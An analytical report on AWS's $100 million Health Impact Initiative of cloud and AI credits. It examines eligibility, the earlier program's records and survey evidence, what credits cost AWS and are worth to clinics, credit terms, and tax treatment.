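# The Amazon Web Services pledge of $100 million in cloud and AI credits for health equity

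## What AWS promised in November 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the division of Amazon that rents out computers and software over the internet. On November 9, 2026, it announced the Health Impact Initiative, a five-year commitment of $100 million to organizations that work on access to care, women's and children's health, and food insecurity. Hughes (2026) reported in *AWS pledges $100M in cloud, AI credits to close health equity gaps*, an article for the trade outlet Healthcare Dive, that recipients will get credits for AWS's technology rather than cash, and that AWS will take applicants from anywhere in the world.

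Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $20 million a year for five years. AWS pledged about the same yearly amount to its earlier program, the Health Equity Initiative, when it promised $60 million over three years in 2021. It declared that pledge fulfilled in July 2024. Pennic (2026), in *AWS Launches $100M Health Impact Initiative to Scale Agentic and Cloud Tech*, describes the new program as a significant expansion of what came before. The total is larger because AWS has committed to more years.

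### How a credit works

Cloud computing means renting computing capacity in another company's data centers and using it over the internet. A clinic can keep patient records or analyze scans this way instead of buying its own machines and hiring people to maintain them. The provider measures what the customer uses, such as gigabytes stored or hours of processing, and sends a bill, usually every month.

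A cloud credit is a dollar amount that AWS deducts from a customer's bill. Suppose a network of clinics receives $30,000 in credits and runs an appointment system that costs $2,000 a month on AWS. The credits cover the bill for fifteen months, after which the network pays it in full. They can't pay for the nurse who answers patients' questions or the phones on which patients get their reminders. Chain Store Age's *Amazon pledges $100 million in 'cloud credit' for underserved students*, an article on a similar AWS pledge to educational organizations, explains that credits "essentially act like cash" for offsetting the cost of AWS services, though this helps only organizations that want to buy those services.

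An AI credit works the same way, except that the customer spends it on AI services, typically to run a language model (a program that processes and generates text).

The announcement also promises "agentic services," in which an AI model carries out a task of several steps, such as calling a patient who is overdue for a checkup, offering some dates and booking the appointment. A news report on another AWS program, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), describes such systems as able to carry out tasks and make decisions with limited human intervention. Pennic's examples for the health program include software that contacts patients on its own and software that sorts incoming calls by urgency. Pennic also counts predictive analytics as agentic, which stretches the word, because forecasting which patients will miss their appointments doesn't involve acting on the forecast.

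Health equity is the aim that avoidable social disadvantage should not reduce anyone's chance of good health. If a woman's cancer goes unnoticed because the nearest clinic is a day's travel away, that is a failure of equity, because somebody could remove the cause. Some differences in health, such as old people being sicker than young people, are not failures of equity because no policy will change them. AWS describes the problem similarly, saying that health depends largely on where people are born, how they grow up, and where they work and live, and that most people control little of this.

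### Who can apply, and on what terms

Many kinds of organizations can apply. Hughes lists health nonprofits, governments and research groups. Robinson (2026), in *AWS Health Impact Initiative*, adds industry organizations and technology companies, and Pennic adds care providers such as hospitals. So a startup that sells software to clinics could receive the same kind of credits as a charity that runs a clinic, provided the startup builds for underserved populations.

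Organizations can apply through a public portal or through their AWS account team, the staff who look after an existing customer. The account team route suits organizations that already buy from AWS. In an example from the company's wider social programs, AWS says Columbia University, a longtime customer, first learned about the credits from its account team. A district health office without an account has no such contact and must find the portal itself. That may be a minor hurdle for a well-staffed charity, but it could matter more for the groups that new technology tends to reach last.

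AWS sizes each award to the applicant's estimated needs, according to Hughes, and an awardee has up to two years to use it. "Needs" presumably means computing needs, since credits can buy only computing. If so, a project that runs a large model over thousands of scans would get more than one that sends text reminders to pregnant women, even if the reminders did more for health. That isn't unreasonable, because a recipient would have no use for credits beyond the expected computing bill, but it means the dollar value of an award doesn't show how much good AWS expects from it.

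The two-year limit could be a problem for health projects, which often start slowly because an ethics board has to approve them or a ministry has to sign an agreement about patient data. If the two years start at acceptance and the paperwork takes a year, half the time will be gone before the first patient uses the service.

How AWS will choose among applicants is much less clear. AWS's *Our Impact*, the company's page on its social programs, states the sum, the five years and the three funding areas. It contains no selection criteria, no ceiling on a single award and no duty to report results. Other AWS programs give a rough idea of what to expect:

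- ICTworks' *$250,000 AWS Health Equity Initiative*, a notice for the earlier program, described eligible work in some detail. It included live phone or video consultations, better access to diagnostic services, and the cleaning of existing data sets so that they record race, gender or disability more accurately. If $250,000 were the typical award in the new program, $100 million would cover 400 of them.
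- For a $50 million program on generative AI in the public sector, AWS wrote that it would decide on "a variety of factors," and it left the list of factors open.

Without selection criteria, outsiders can't tell whether AWS prefers projects that would help the worst-off patients or those most likely to grow into large customers, though the two may overlap. If awardees have no duty to report, what the public learns about results will depend on what AWS and the awardees choose to release.

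### The three areas

The first area, access to health services, seems broad enough to include almost any health project for underserved people. Robinson's description covers community services, outpatient care, hospitals and diagnostic testing. It also includes medical research and the strengthening of health infrastructure in rural and remote places, in low- and middle-income countries, and in communities where disease is unusually common. To show the area's importance, Robinson cites the earlier program, in which 92% of awardees worked on access or quality. That figure reflects what AWS chose to fund and doesn't measure how large the need is.

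The second area is research and innovation in women's and children's health. AWS wants more inclusive studies, better health data sets, and work on genetic risks specific to children or to one sex, in the hope of developing treatments that fit these patients more closely. Robinson reports that AWS supports this choice by saying that just 5% of health research funding addresses women's health and that up to half of the medicines children receive lack clinical validation in children.

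The 5% figure has circulated for a while and also appears in AWS's *Building a healthier future for women*, a blog post for Women's Health Month. The Conversationalist's *Female Futures on a Chip* (2026), a magazine article about laboratory models of female organs, gives the same figure and links it to a 2024 article on nature.com, the scientific publisher's site. All of these sources repeat the figure rather than measuring it again, so their agreement is not further evidence for it. The wording also varies, with AWS referring to health research funding and the Conversationalist to "global funding" for a field it calls both under-researched and underfunded.

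The meaning of the 5% figure depends on how "women's health" is defined and whose spending is counted. If the term covers only conditions specific to women, such as endometriosis or complications of pregnancy, then a heart disease trial that enrolls as many women as men contributes nothing to the 5%, even though women stand to benefit from it. If it covers any research into how disease differs in women, 5% is far more damning. The choice of funders also matters because drug companies and public agencies spend on different things. The safe reading is that research specific to women gets a small share of the total, and the figure does not show that the other 95% goes to men.

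The figure on children's medicines is harder to rely on, because Robinson attributes it to AWS and names no study behind it. "Up to half" is also a ceiling, so the typical share could be much lower. It is unclear whether the figure is a share of drugs or of prescriptions, and the two could differ widely if a few well-studied drugs make up most of what children take. Doctors do often give children drugs that companies tested only in adults, adjusting the dose by weight or age. They then have less evidence about the right dose and the side effects, though this doesn't make the drug unsafe.

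If both figures are roughly right, there is a shortage of studies. Credits can help with the large amounts of storage and computation that modern research involves, but not with recruiting children into a trial or paying the staff who run it. This may be why the work AWS describes in the second area focuses so heavily on data.

The third area is food, which the sources describe differently. Hughes writes of food insecurity, Pennic of improving global nutrition, and AWS of "healthy food for all," which could cover both. Food insecurity means that a household can't count on getting enough to eat, while nutrition concerns what is in the diet, and a family with plenty of calories can still eat badly. Software that helps a food bank move its stock before it spoils addresses food insecurity, while an app that plans meals for people with diabetes addresses nutrition.

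### Eve's Ark and the Kenyan providers

AWS features one customer, Eve's Ark, on its own page. Robinson says Eve's Ark has used AWS to preserve more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of research data on women's health.

Credits are well suited to this kind of project. Storage on that scale produces a large and fairly predictable cloud bill, which credits can cover for a time. But the archive will still need to be stored somewhere when the credits run out, and providers charge for storage every month. Eve's Ark had also saved the data by the day of the announcement, so the petabyte can't count as a result of the new program. The figure measures only the volume of data, and whether women get better care because of it depends on who uses the data and what they find.

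Less is documented about the Kenyan side of the launch. Whitehead (2026) reported in *AWS Commits $100m in Cloud and AI Credits to Health Projects*, a day after the announcement, that Kenyan providers were among the participants. The article is tagged "TibERbu Healthnet". The five-year program was then on its second day, so participants had plans at most.

One example of such a plan comes from Savannah Informatics Global Health Institute, a Kenyan awardee of the earlier program. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, described its project as focused on reproductive, maternal, newborn and child health in Nairobi, Kisumu and several other areas. The institute set out to combine AI-driven digital tools with local training and work with community groups, to improve people's understanding of health and make care easier to get. Credits do not cover the human labor that makes up much of this work.

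Early coverage mostly relayed the announcement, though Hughes did put the distinction between credits and cash near the top. In Kenya, Njaaga's *Sh13bn initiative targets global healthcare gaps through AI* converted the sum into 13 billion shillings. The article's summary makes clear that this will take the form of AI and computing resources, but someone who saw only the headline could easily think clinics would receive money.

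### The company's argument

Rowland Illing, the chief medical officer of AWS, made the case for the program in the official announcement and a LinkedIn post, both of which Robinson quotes. His main point is that "AI can do a lot, but it doesn't reach everyone on its ..." Illing holds that AI and agents are already transforming health services, but that the communities with the greatest need often miss out because tools reach a community only when some organization knows how to obtain and use them. In his view, the organizations closest to those communities are the natural ones to do this, but they need help with "getting access and building," which the initiative is meant to provide.

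The first half of this argument is easy to believe. Robinson cites a World Economic Forum projection that generative AI in healthcare will be worth $491 billion by 2032, and companies competing for a market of that size will go first to the hospitals that can pay. Ordinary business would not bring the same tools to a rural clinic at the same time. But the argument assumes that the tools improve health once they get there, which is a separate claim that needs evidence from trials.

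Much also depends on what the local organizations lack. Illing names two things, access and the ability to build. Credits provide access, at least for a couple of years. Building requires skilled people, and AWS's dealings with its paying customers suggest that a shortage of them is a serious obstacle. In August 2026, allAfrica reported, the company announced that it would spend $1 billion on a new team that places thousands of AI specialists inside customers' organizations. The team was meant to help businesses move from experimenting with AI to using it in their everyday operations. Robinson describes the health program's aim in nearly the same terms, as moving projects from prototypes into production.

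If businesses with their own engineering departments need that much help, a clinic network with one IT employee probably needs more. On its page about its social programs, AWS promises technical guidance to social enterprises, and technical expertise alongside the credits in its education program. On the same page, it describes the Health Impact Initiative as a commitment of AI, agentic services and cloud infrastructure, but doesn't mention people to help set them up. AWS may well provide such help anyway, and how much of it awardees get could matter as much as the size of their credits.

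## What the earlier program's records and survey show

AWS has given cloud credits to health organizations since 2020, so its own record is the obvious place to look for evidence on the new pledge. Nearly all the figures come from AWS or Amazon. They are enough to work out how much AWS gave, how fast, and to how many organizations, but they include very little on whether patients' health improved.

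### From COVID-19 tests to $60 million

In early 2020 AWS started the Diagnostic Development Initiative, a program of $20 million in credits and expert help for organizations working on COVID-19 tests. By the fall of 2021 it had supported 87 organizations in 17 countries, including nonprofits, research institutions, startups and large businesses. AWS reported these figures in *New global program to help customers develop solutions to improve health outcomes*, its blog post announcing the Health Equity Initiative.

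The Health Equity Initiative applied the same model to a much wider set of problems. AWS committed $40 million in credits and technical expertise over three years. AIwire (2022), a technology news site, dates the launch to September 2021. GeekWire, a Seattle site that covers Amazon closely, reported the $40 million at the time and quoted Max Peterson, then the head of AWS's public sector business, as saying that modern technology "is not a silver bullet" for health inequity.

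On the page that marks the program's end, AWS now writes that it pledged $60 million in 2021. It pledged $40 million that year and added $20 million in January 2024, when the three-year program had about eight months left. If anything, AWS undersells itself with the new figure, because it gave 50% more than it first promised. But the figure also suggests that AWS had planned on $20 million a year from the start.

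In the first year, AWS awarded $14 million to nearly 90 organizations, according to Amazon. In 2023 it awarded $16.8 million to 125 organizations, and Amazon reported a total of more than $32 million to 229 organizations by the end of that year. By the time the program closed in July 2024, AWS had awarded $60 million to 403 organizations in 39 countries, according to Amazon's sustainability summary for 2024.

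Differences between successive totals show that AWS awarded credits at an uneven pace. About $28 million, nearly half of the whole program, went to 174 organizations in the first seven months of 2024, or roughly $4 million a month, compared with $1.4 million a month in 2023. The increase may simply reflect one or two large batches of awards, since AWS had just added $20 million and took applications three times a year. The timing still matters for any count of results, because more than two in five awardees had held their credits for no more than half a year when the program ended.

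Some of the figures are inconsistent. In January 2024 AWS said the $60 million covered both credits and technical expertise, but Amazon's summary lists all of it as credits. Pennic puts the roughly 400 awardees in 80 countries, while Amazon puts them in 39. The larger figure may include every country where awardees work, or it may refer to the 600 organizations that AWS says it has supported through all its health programs. Amazon's figure seems safer for the Health Equity Initiative because it comes from the company's own annual reporting.

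The $60 million is the total awarded, so it would include any credits that went unused, for example because a project stalled.

### The size of an average award

The $60 million averages about $149,000 for each of the 403 awardees. The average credit would be lower if AWS delivered any of the $60 million as expertise. The average was about $156,000 in the first year, $134,000 in 2023 and $161,000 in 2024, all well below the $250,000 in the call for applications that ICTworks circulated.

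At the same average of $149,000 per award, the new $100 million would pay for about 670 awards. A small charity thinking of applying would also want to know how much the awards varied in size, because a few very large awards and several hundred small ones would produce the same average as awards of similar size.

The program supported organizations that had little in common. One early awardee, the South African company Hyrax Biosciences, makes software that analyzes viral genomes to track how viruses change. Another, the Seattle startup Hurone AI, built an app that cancer doctors in Rwanda use to monitor patients remotely. Amazon cites estimates that the country has 10 to 20 such doctors for nearly 13 million people. An Arizona company, eVisit, let emergency crews connect 911 callers to a doctor by video to avoid unnecessary hospital trips. AWS also supported a taxi service for women in labor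 in Tanzania and Lesotho that runs through mobile phones.

Credits would help Hyrax because computing was a bottleneck there. Simon Travers, its chief executive, told Amazon that the company could process raw genetic data in hours instead of days or weeks. The cloud bill was probably never the taxi service's main expense, since somebody has to pay for cars, drivers and fuel.

### The same money per year, with different aims

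The two programs each come to about $20 million a year if the earlier one includes the money AWS added in 2024, which raised its total from $40 million to $60 million. The new yearly rate is about 50% higher than the original pledge's rate of about $13 million, but the $60 million total is the right comparison for judging whether AWS is giving more than it recently gave. By that comparison, it is not. The earlier program finished in about 34 months, so its actual rate was slightly above $21 million a year, and inflation makes the new $20 million worth a little less.

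More than two years also passed between the programs. After July 2024, AWS pointed health organizations to its other schemes, such as the Imagine Grant for nonprofits and Activate for startups. It still gave to health, including a $10 million commitment in 2024 to the Cancer AI Alliance, which explores uses of AI in cancer research and care.

The aims changed several times, even within the earlier program.

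| When | Areas AWS said it would support |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | Access to health services; social determinants of health; better data on groups that health statistics miss |
| September 2022 | The same three, plus diagnostics |
| January 2024 | Access to culturally responsive health services; social and community support; the effects of climate change on health |
| November 2026 | Access to health services; women's and children's health; healthy food |

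Access is the only area on every list. In 2021 AWS invited projects on the social determinants of health, which are the conditions in which people live, including housing, transport, schooling and food. Of these, only food has its own area in the new program. Climate change became a priority in January 2024, six months before the earlier program closed, but is not one of the three current areas. Women's and children's health is newly listed as an area, although AWS had already funded work on it, including that of Jacaranda Health, a nonprofit that serves mothers in sub-Saharan Africa.

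Some of the older aims remain under new headings, so the program has changed less than it appears. According to Robinson, work on diagnostic testing can qualify as access, and better data sets now fall under women's and children's health. A team that won an award for a testing tool in 2022 could probably apply again.

According to Robinson, AWS based the new areas on customer feedback, peer-reviewed research and its earlier social investments. Robinson doesn't explain why AWS dropped climate or renamed the program. The program still directs its support to underserved populations, although its new name omits the word "equity."

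### What 83 awardees answered

The main evidence that AWS's gift meets a real need is an evaluation of 83 past awardees, which Pennic describes as independent. Sixty percent of the awardees said the cost of cloud hosting and computing was the largest obstacle to modernizing technology in the regions where they work. The awardees also ranked AWS credits as their most pressing operational need. If that is typical of health organizations, it is sensible to give them credits.

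Whether the 60% share is typical of all 403 awardees depends on how the evaluators found these 83 organizations, and Pennic names neither the evaluators nor their method. If they drew the 83 at random from all awardees, the standard error would be the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 83, or 5.4 percentage points. Correcting for the fact that the sample includes about a fifth of all awardees lowers the error to 4.8 points. The usual 95% margin is about twice as large, or roughly 9 points, so the true share among all awardees would probably lie between 51% and 69%.

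Evaluations like this rarely get a random sample, because people choose whether to answer. Awardees whose projects had failed, or who never used their credits, may well have been less inclined to reply. The true share could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 320 awardees had the same main obstacle as the majority, to 92%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the 9-point margin covers only random sampling error and leaves out this much larger uncertainty.

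A bigger problem is that awardees are an unusual group, even if all of them answer the survey. They all applied for cloud credits, so they had already decided that they needed computing and wanted help paying for it. A clinic held back mainly by unreliable power or a shortage of nurses has little reason to apply, and the survey excludes clinics that didn't apply. AWS knows that such clinics exist. In December 2023, it joined an alliance that brings electricity and internet connections to health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa, and it pledged both cash and credits to that effort.

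Recipients also have a reason to praise a gift they hope to get again. Even honest answers could be skewed, because an organization that has just spent two years building on AWS will be thinking about its cloud bill, particularly if its credits are about to run out. The ranking of needs is also hard to interpret because it depends on which options the awardees were given. Credits might rank first on a list of types of technical support but fourth on one that included unrestricted cash.

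Past awardees are a fair guide to the people who will apply to the new program, because those applicants will select themselves in much the same way, and most of them will probably find credits useful. The survey is much weaker evidence that computing costs are what holds back health organizations in poor areas. Only 60% of awardees named computing costs, though they had every reason to, and the share is probably lower among health organizations in general.

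Robinson reports that 92% of the earlier awardees worked on access or quality and 53% used AI or machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from data. The other 47% presumably used ordinary software for things like records, messages and video calls.

The 53% would be more useful with data on results, but Robinson's figures cover only what the awardees used. If the awardees who used AI had done better than the rest, that would support the new program's emphasis on AI and agents. It would still be indirect evidence about software that phones patients by itself, because the earlier program ended before agents were in common use.

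### Whether this was the Deloitte survey

AWS also cites a survey on its closing page, where it says that by June 2024 the program had supported more than 400 customers and reached 109 million people, "according to an external survey from Deloitte," the accounting and consulting firm. Readers might assume that this survey was the evaluation of 83 awardees, since both came from outside AWS and dealt with the same program.

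The published details don't establish that the two are the same study. Pennic doesn't mention Deloitte in connection with the evaluation, AWS doesn't mention 83 awardees on its page, and no finding appears in both accounts. The percentages don't settle the question either. All three are possible with 83 answers (50 is 60%, 76 is 92%, and 44 is 53%), but so are most whole percentages, and the last two could just as easily come from AWS's records on all 403. It is safest to treat the two as separate studies unless AWS or Deloitte says otherwise.

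If the 109 million figure covers all 403 awardees, it averages about 270,000 people each. If Deloitte added up numbers reported by only 83 awardees, the average is 1.3 million each, and the true total for the program would be higher.

Alternatively, Deloitte might have scaled up the answers from a sample to cover all awardees. That would be risky, because the number of people reached is likely to vary widely between awardees. If 83 answers represented 403 awardees, each answer would count almost five times, so a single awardee that reported reaching 20 million people would add 97 million to the total.

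Deloitte is also a business partner of AWS. In an August 2024 press release, a few weeks after the program closed, Deloitte (2024) called itself an AWS Premier Tier Services Partner with more than 16,000 AWS-certified professionals. It was AWS's global public sector partner of the year in 2023, and it sells its own healthcare products that run on AWS. It therefore benefits when health organizations move to AWS and has an interest in staying on good terms with the company.

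The number could still be right. Deloitte audits other companies as part of its business and would risk some embarrassment by inventing figures. "External" is an accurate word for the survey, but it should reassure readers less than "disinterested" would. The survey questions, the response rate and Deloitte's method of adding up the answers would do far more to settle whether the number is right, but AWS's closing page includes none of them.

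### 109 million people at 55 cents each

Reaching someone, in this sense, means having some contact with them through a service. AWS's current page on social programs gives the same figure of 109 million, but now uses the stronger term "lives impacted" and attributes the figure to its health investments since 2021 in general. A text message that a patient deletes unread can count as reaching that patient, but it has an impact on the patient's life only in a loose sense.

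Even "reached" is ambiguous. Hyrax, whose software helps laboratories read virus genomes, could count the scientists who use the software, the patients whose samples they sequence, or the whole population of a country that uses the results to plan its response. Those counts might range from dozens to tens of millions, so adding up the answers of 403 organizations requires a rule for such cases.

If both totals are accurate, $60 million for 109 million people is 55 cents per person. That covers only AWS's share of the cost, because the awardees paid their staff and most other expenses from other sources.

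Double counting would make the reported total higher than the real number of people reached. If a pregnant woman gets text messages from one awardee and her clinic keeps its records with another, both can truthfully report reaching her, and a survey that adds up their reports will count her twice. The same can happen inside one organization if it counts visits or accounts instead of patients. Surveyors can reduce the problem by asking about overlaps, but they can't remove it without comparing patient lists, which privacy rules would usually forbid.

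The lack of a counterfactual probably matters more. Many awardees had patients before AWS gave them anything and would have kept serving most of them without the credits. A donor wants to know the cost of each additional person, meaning someone the service reached only because of the credits. That cost is $60 million divided by the number of additional people, which is 109 million multiplied by the share who are distinct people and then by the share of those who are additional.

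Nobody has published either share, so these figures are only illustrations. If half of the 109 million are repeats, the cost is $1.10 per distinct person. If none are repeats but the credits were responsible for a tenth of the people reached, the cost is $5.50 per additional person. With both adjustments, it is $11, twenty times the original figure.

Many of the awards came late, so a low share of additional people is quite plausible. By the end of June, the 174 organizations that joined in 2024 had held their credits for at most six months, and some probably for only weeks. If they reported everyone their services reached, most of those people were likely already patients. If Deloitte left these organizations out, the 109 million came from the other 229, and the cost per person should also exclude the newcomers' $28 million.

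Other errors understate the program's benefits. The count stopped in June 2024, when many awardees still had credits to spend and more people to reach. It also leaves out some kinds of benefit, such as health authorities spotting a variant a week earlier. Even $11 for each additional person would be cheap if the service helped that person a lot, but 55 cents or $11 could equally pay for a message that changed nothing.

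### FOLX and Healthvana

AWS's January 2024 post includes short reports on individual awardees. One is FOLX, an American startup that began in 2020 and offers online healthcare to LGBTQIA+ patients, including primary care, mental health services and gender-affirming care. AWS reports that with the program's support, FOLX expanded from 26 states to all 50 and increased its subscribers by more than 40%. It was then serving tens of thousands of patients.

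A report like this can establish that the awardee runs a real service on AWS and that the service grew. It can also show how the awardee uses AWS. FOLX needs to host its website, store data, manage logins and connect more than a dozen outside services, and it uses AWS to do so. Ryan Scharer, its chief technology officer, said that this helped FOLX serve a growing number of patients.

The report can't show that FOLX grew because of the credits. Young companies often grow fast, and FOLX was at most four years old. To operate in another 24 states, it also needed clinicians licensed to practice there, whom credits can't pay for. Without AWS's help, FOLX might have grown by 35%, or it might have run short of money and stayed in 26 states. AWS doesn't say over what period the 40% growth took place, so readers can't compare it with FOLX's growth before the award. The number of subscribers also doesn't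 show whether patients' health improved.

AWS presumably chose its examples because they had gone well. If it picked the best three or four of 229 organizations, their results could look impressive even if the program made no difference, since a few awardees would have done well anyway.

Clinics use software from Healthvana, another American company, to communicate with patients, many of whom take pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a medicine that prevents HIV infection if people take it as prescribed. AWS reports that patients with a Healthvana care plan for PrEP were twice as likely to return for their first refill as patients not connected to Healthvana. This is closer to evidence than the growth of FOLX because it is a comparison between people who had the service and people who did not.

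The two groups may have differed from the start. Someone who signs up for a care plan may already be more determined to stay on the medicine, and a clinic that buys patient software may be better at following up by phone. The report doesn't describe any adjustment for such differences, which a randomized trial would address by assigning the plan by chance. "Twice as likely" could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%, which are very different results for a clinic. A first refill is only an early sign that someone will keep taking the medicine, and it is even weaker evidence that they will avoid HIV.

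Healthvana supported more than 500,000 patients over two years, but its contact with many of them may have been slight. It sent more than 20,000 messages a month to help patients keep to their treatment and stay in touch with their providers, or about 480,000 over the two years, slightly less than one per patient. Some patients must have received many messages and a large number none, though those patients may have used the service in other ways, such as reading about their care on a phone. All 500,000 could still be counted as people reached, including those who received no messages.

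A trial could test whether Healthvana's care plan keeps people on PrEP. Measuring what AWS's gift added would require a different comparison, because Healthvana might have offered the same plan to nearly as many patients even if it had paid its own cloud bill.

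## What a credit costs AWS and what it is worth to a health organization

A $100 credit takes $100 off an AWS bill calculated at list prices, the published prices before any discount. AWS usually spends less than $100 on the equipment, electricity and staff needed to provide the service. A clinic may also gain less than $100, because without the credit it might have bought less or paid a discounted price. The $100 million pledge is therefore measured at list prices, and is probably higher than both the cost to AWS and the benefit to awardees.

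### Under five hours of sales

Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports AWS sales of $45.98 billion for the three months to September 30. That is about $20.8 million an hour over 92 days (2,208 hours), so $100 million equals about 4.8 hours of sales. Spread over five years, the pledge comes to slightly less than one hour of sales a year. It will shrink relative to sales if AWS grows by over 40% in both 2027 and 2028, as Amazon (2026) projects. Still, $20 million a year can be a large sum for the charities that receive it.

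AWS's operating income, its sales minus the costs of running the business, was $17.77 billion in the same quarter. That was 38.6% of sales, its operating margin, so AWS spent about 61 cents for every dollar it took in. A first guess is therefore that honoring the whole $100 million pledge costs AWS about $61 million.

That guess is rough, partly because the sales figure is what customers paid after discounts. If customers pay 20% below list price on average (an invented figure), services listed at $100 bring in $80, and 61% of that is only about $49.

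The margin is also an average across everything AWS does. AWS's costs include research, sales staff and a share of the price of data centers it built years ago, and one more clinic adds almost nothing to any of these. If the clinic's work runs on servers that would otherwise be idle, the extra cost is mostly electricity and could be far below $49.

Other factors push the cost up. Companies spread the price of equipment over the years they use it, so this year's margin partly reflects machines that AWS bought when they were cheaper. New machines will cost more. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that Nvidia's increases apply to systems it ships from early 2027.

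### Scarce chips and lost sales

D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the new capacity almost as quickly. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expected the company to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely on AI data centers. He also said that AWS had sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026).

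When paying customers are waiting for every chip, AWS loses a sale for each hour an awardee uses. The credit then costs AWS those lost sales, which could be close to the full $100.

Computer hardware normally gets cheaper as it ages, so rising prices for reserved AI chips give some idea of the shortage. In January 2026, AWS raised the price of one server with eight Nvidia chips from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. The Miami Herald reported another rise of about 20% on some chips from July 1. After that rise, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed the same server at $47.76 an hour, 38% more than before January.

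Health projects are more likely to rent ordinary servers by the hour or to run models through Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models from several companies, because most don't need to reserve whole servers of AI chips. AWS keeps some capacity free for both, so serving a typical awardee probably costs it much less than losing a chip reservation. But a credit doesn't guarantee that a server is available, and InfoQ also describes engineers who had trouble getting ordinary servers on demand.

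If a charity would have paid AWS $100 anyway, a $100 credit costs AWS the full $100 in lost revenue, even when AWS has plenty of capacity. If the charity would have bought nothing, the credit costs AWS only the extra expense of serving it. The credits that cost AWS most are therefore often the ones that help recipients most, because they replace a bill the recipient would otherwise have paid.

### What a clinic gains from $100

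Suppose a clinic gets $100 in credits and would otherwise have used services with a list price of $60. It would have paid $48 for them after a 20% discount, so the credit saves it $48. It uses the other $40 in credit for services it didn't think worth buying at full price. If it values these at half their price, it gains another $20, and the whole credit is worth $68 to the clinic.

A $100 credit could be worth anywhere from zero to $100 to a health organization. A clinic that already pays list price for more cloud services than the credit covers gains the full $100, but the credit is worth nothing to a clinic that can't find anyone to set up the software.

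AWS charges lower rates to customers who commit to buying for a longer period, through products such as Savings Plans. Credits can't cover the upfront fees for these products, and customers can't combine credits with AWS's other promotional offers unless AWS agrees.

Some of the credits may also replace help that was already available. Nonprofits can pay an administrative fee to get a $5,000 credit through TechSoup, which supplies donated technology to charities. That might cover the cloud bill of a small charity that spends a few thousand dollars a year, in which case a larger award would add little.

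### The terms attached to a credit

AWS last updated its general terms for promotional credits in December 2024. The terms apply to all promotional credits, but a separate agreement for a particular project takes precedence where the two conflict. An awardee of the new program may therefore get different terms from those below.

Each credit has an expiry date, and the customer loses whatever it hasn't used by the end of the billing period that includes that date. Credits from the new program last two years, compared with one year under two of AWS's standing programs, one for nonprofits and one for researchers. AWS can also cancel a credit at any time, and it doesn't refund expired or canceled credits.

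Forfeited credits cost AWS nothing, which lowers the cost of the pledge. If awardees used 80% of their credits and each dollar of used credit cost AWS 61 cents, the $100 million pledge would cost AWS about $49 million.

**Excluded services.** Unless AWS makes an exception, credits don't cover its training courses, certification exams, consultants (AWS Professional Services) or top tiers of technical support. They also don't cover AWS Marketplace, where other companies sell software. A hospital with a large IT department can manage without these, but they include most of the paid help that a clinic network with one IT employee would want. The customer must also pay any sales taxes.

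A credit has no cash value. A recipient can share it among its own linked accounts but can't sell it, rent it out or pass it to another organization. A credit becomes void if the recipient sells it.

AWS requires a valid credit card to open an account and bills the customer for any use beyond the credit. A programming mistake that leaves a large server running over a weekend could use up a clinic's credit and result in a bill for the clinic.

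**Milestones and reports.** If AWS gives a credit for a specific project, the recipient can use it only for that project. If they have agreed on milestones, the credit depends on meeting them, and AWS decides whether the recipient has met them. The recipient must also give AWS details of its progress when asked. AWS can therefore collect information about results privately, even though its page on the new program includes no duty to report them.

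Recipients need AWS's written consent before they issue a press release or make any other public disclosure about their credits. This probably wouldn't stop a clinic from publishing a study of its own software, but it might well keep it from reporting how much of its credit went unused, which future applicants would like to know.

The conditions also require a contractor that uses credits on a project for a health ministry to tell the ministry about them and pass on their full value as a discount.

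In the terms, AWS is frank about its commercial interest, writing that a credit "serves merely as a means to provide an incentive to use our Services." That wording covers every promotional credit, including those for startups, and is not specific to the health program. AWS therefore gives credits to health charities under the same general terms that it uses to win customers.

### Tax and bookkeeping

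A $100 cloud credit should not produce a $100 charitable deduction for AWS, though people often suspect that donors deduct the full list price of gifts like this. Under US law, a company can deduct gifts of money or property to a qualifying charity, within limits, but Treasury regulations rule out a deduction for the value of donated services. Letting a charity use equipment for free doesn't qualify either, and cloud computing is a mixture of services and equipment use.

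AWS can still deduct what it spends on electricity, staff and equipment, as any business does. If honoring the credit costs $61, the deduction saves AWS about $13 at the federal corporate rate of 21%, leaving an after-tax cost of about $48.

The rule is less harsh than it looks, because AWS earns no taxable income from a service it gives away. If it instead sold the service for $100 and donated the cash, its costs would still be $61, and the deduction would at best cancel out the $100 of income, leaving its tax the same. Since 2026, donating cash has had a slight tax disadvantage, because companies can deduct charitable gifts only to the extent that they exceed 1% of taxable income.

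American nonprofits that follow standard accounting rules record gifts of goods or services at fair value, which is roughly the market price. The gift counts as revenue, and the nonprofit records a matching expense as it uses the gift. If a clinic uses $30,000 worth of donated services, its revenue and expenses both rise by $30,000, and its surplus and bank balance do not change. If the clinic could have bought those services for $24,000, the right figure for its books is probably $24,000, even if AWS's list price is higher.

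A nonprofit doesn't record a conditional gift as revenue until it meets the conditions, so a clinic with a $150,000 award that depends on milestones shouldn't record the $150,000 on the day it receives the award.

Readers can usually identify these gifts in a nonprofit's audited statements, which must show in-kind gifts separately from cash and explain how the nonprofit valued them. The annual tax return, Form 990, leaves donated services out of contributions, so a clinic may report more revenue in its audited statements than on its tax return. Clinics outside the United States follow their own countries' rules.

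### What applicants have to supply

The earlier program capped awards at $250,000 per application (Vota, 2024, *Apply Now*). Private companies also had to contribute at least 25% of the amount they requested, in cash or in kind, so a startup that applied for the full $250,000 needed at least $62,500 of its own resources. Charities and public bodies did not have to contribute.

The best guide to the new application form may be AWS's Education Equity Initiative, a similar program for digital learning that awards up to $100,000 for 12 months. AWS asks those applicants for:

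- an estimate of their cloud costs over 12 months, made with AWS's online price calculator
- at least three milestones, with the AWS technology that each will use
- confirmation that somebody in the organization can already build on AWS
- answers to two surveys on the project's reach and impact

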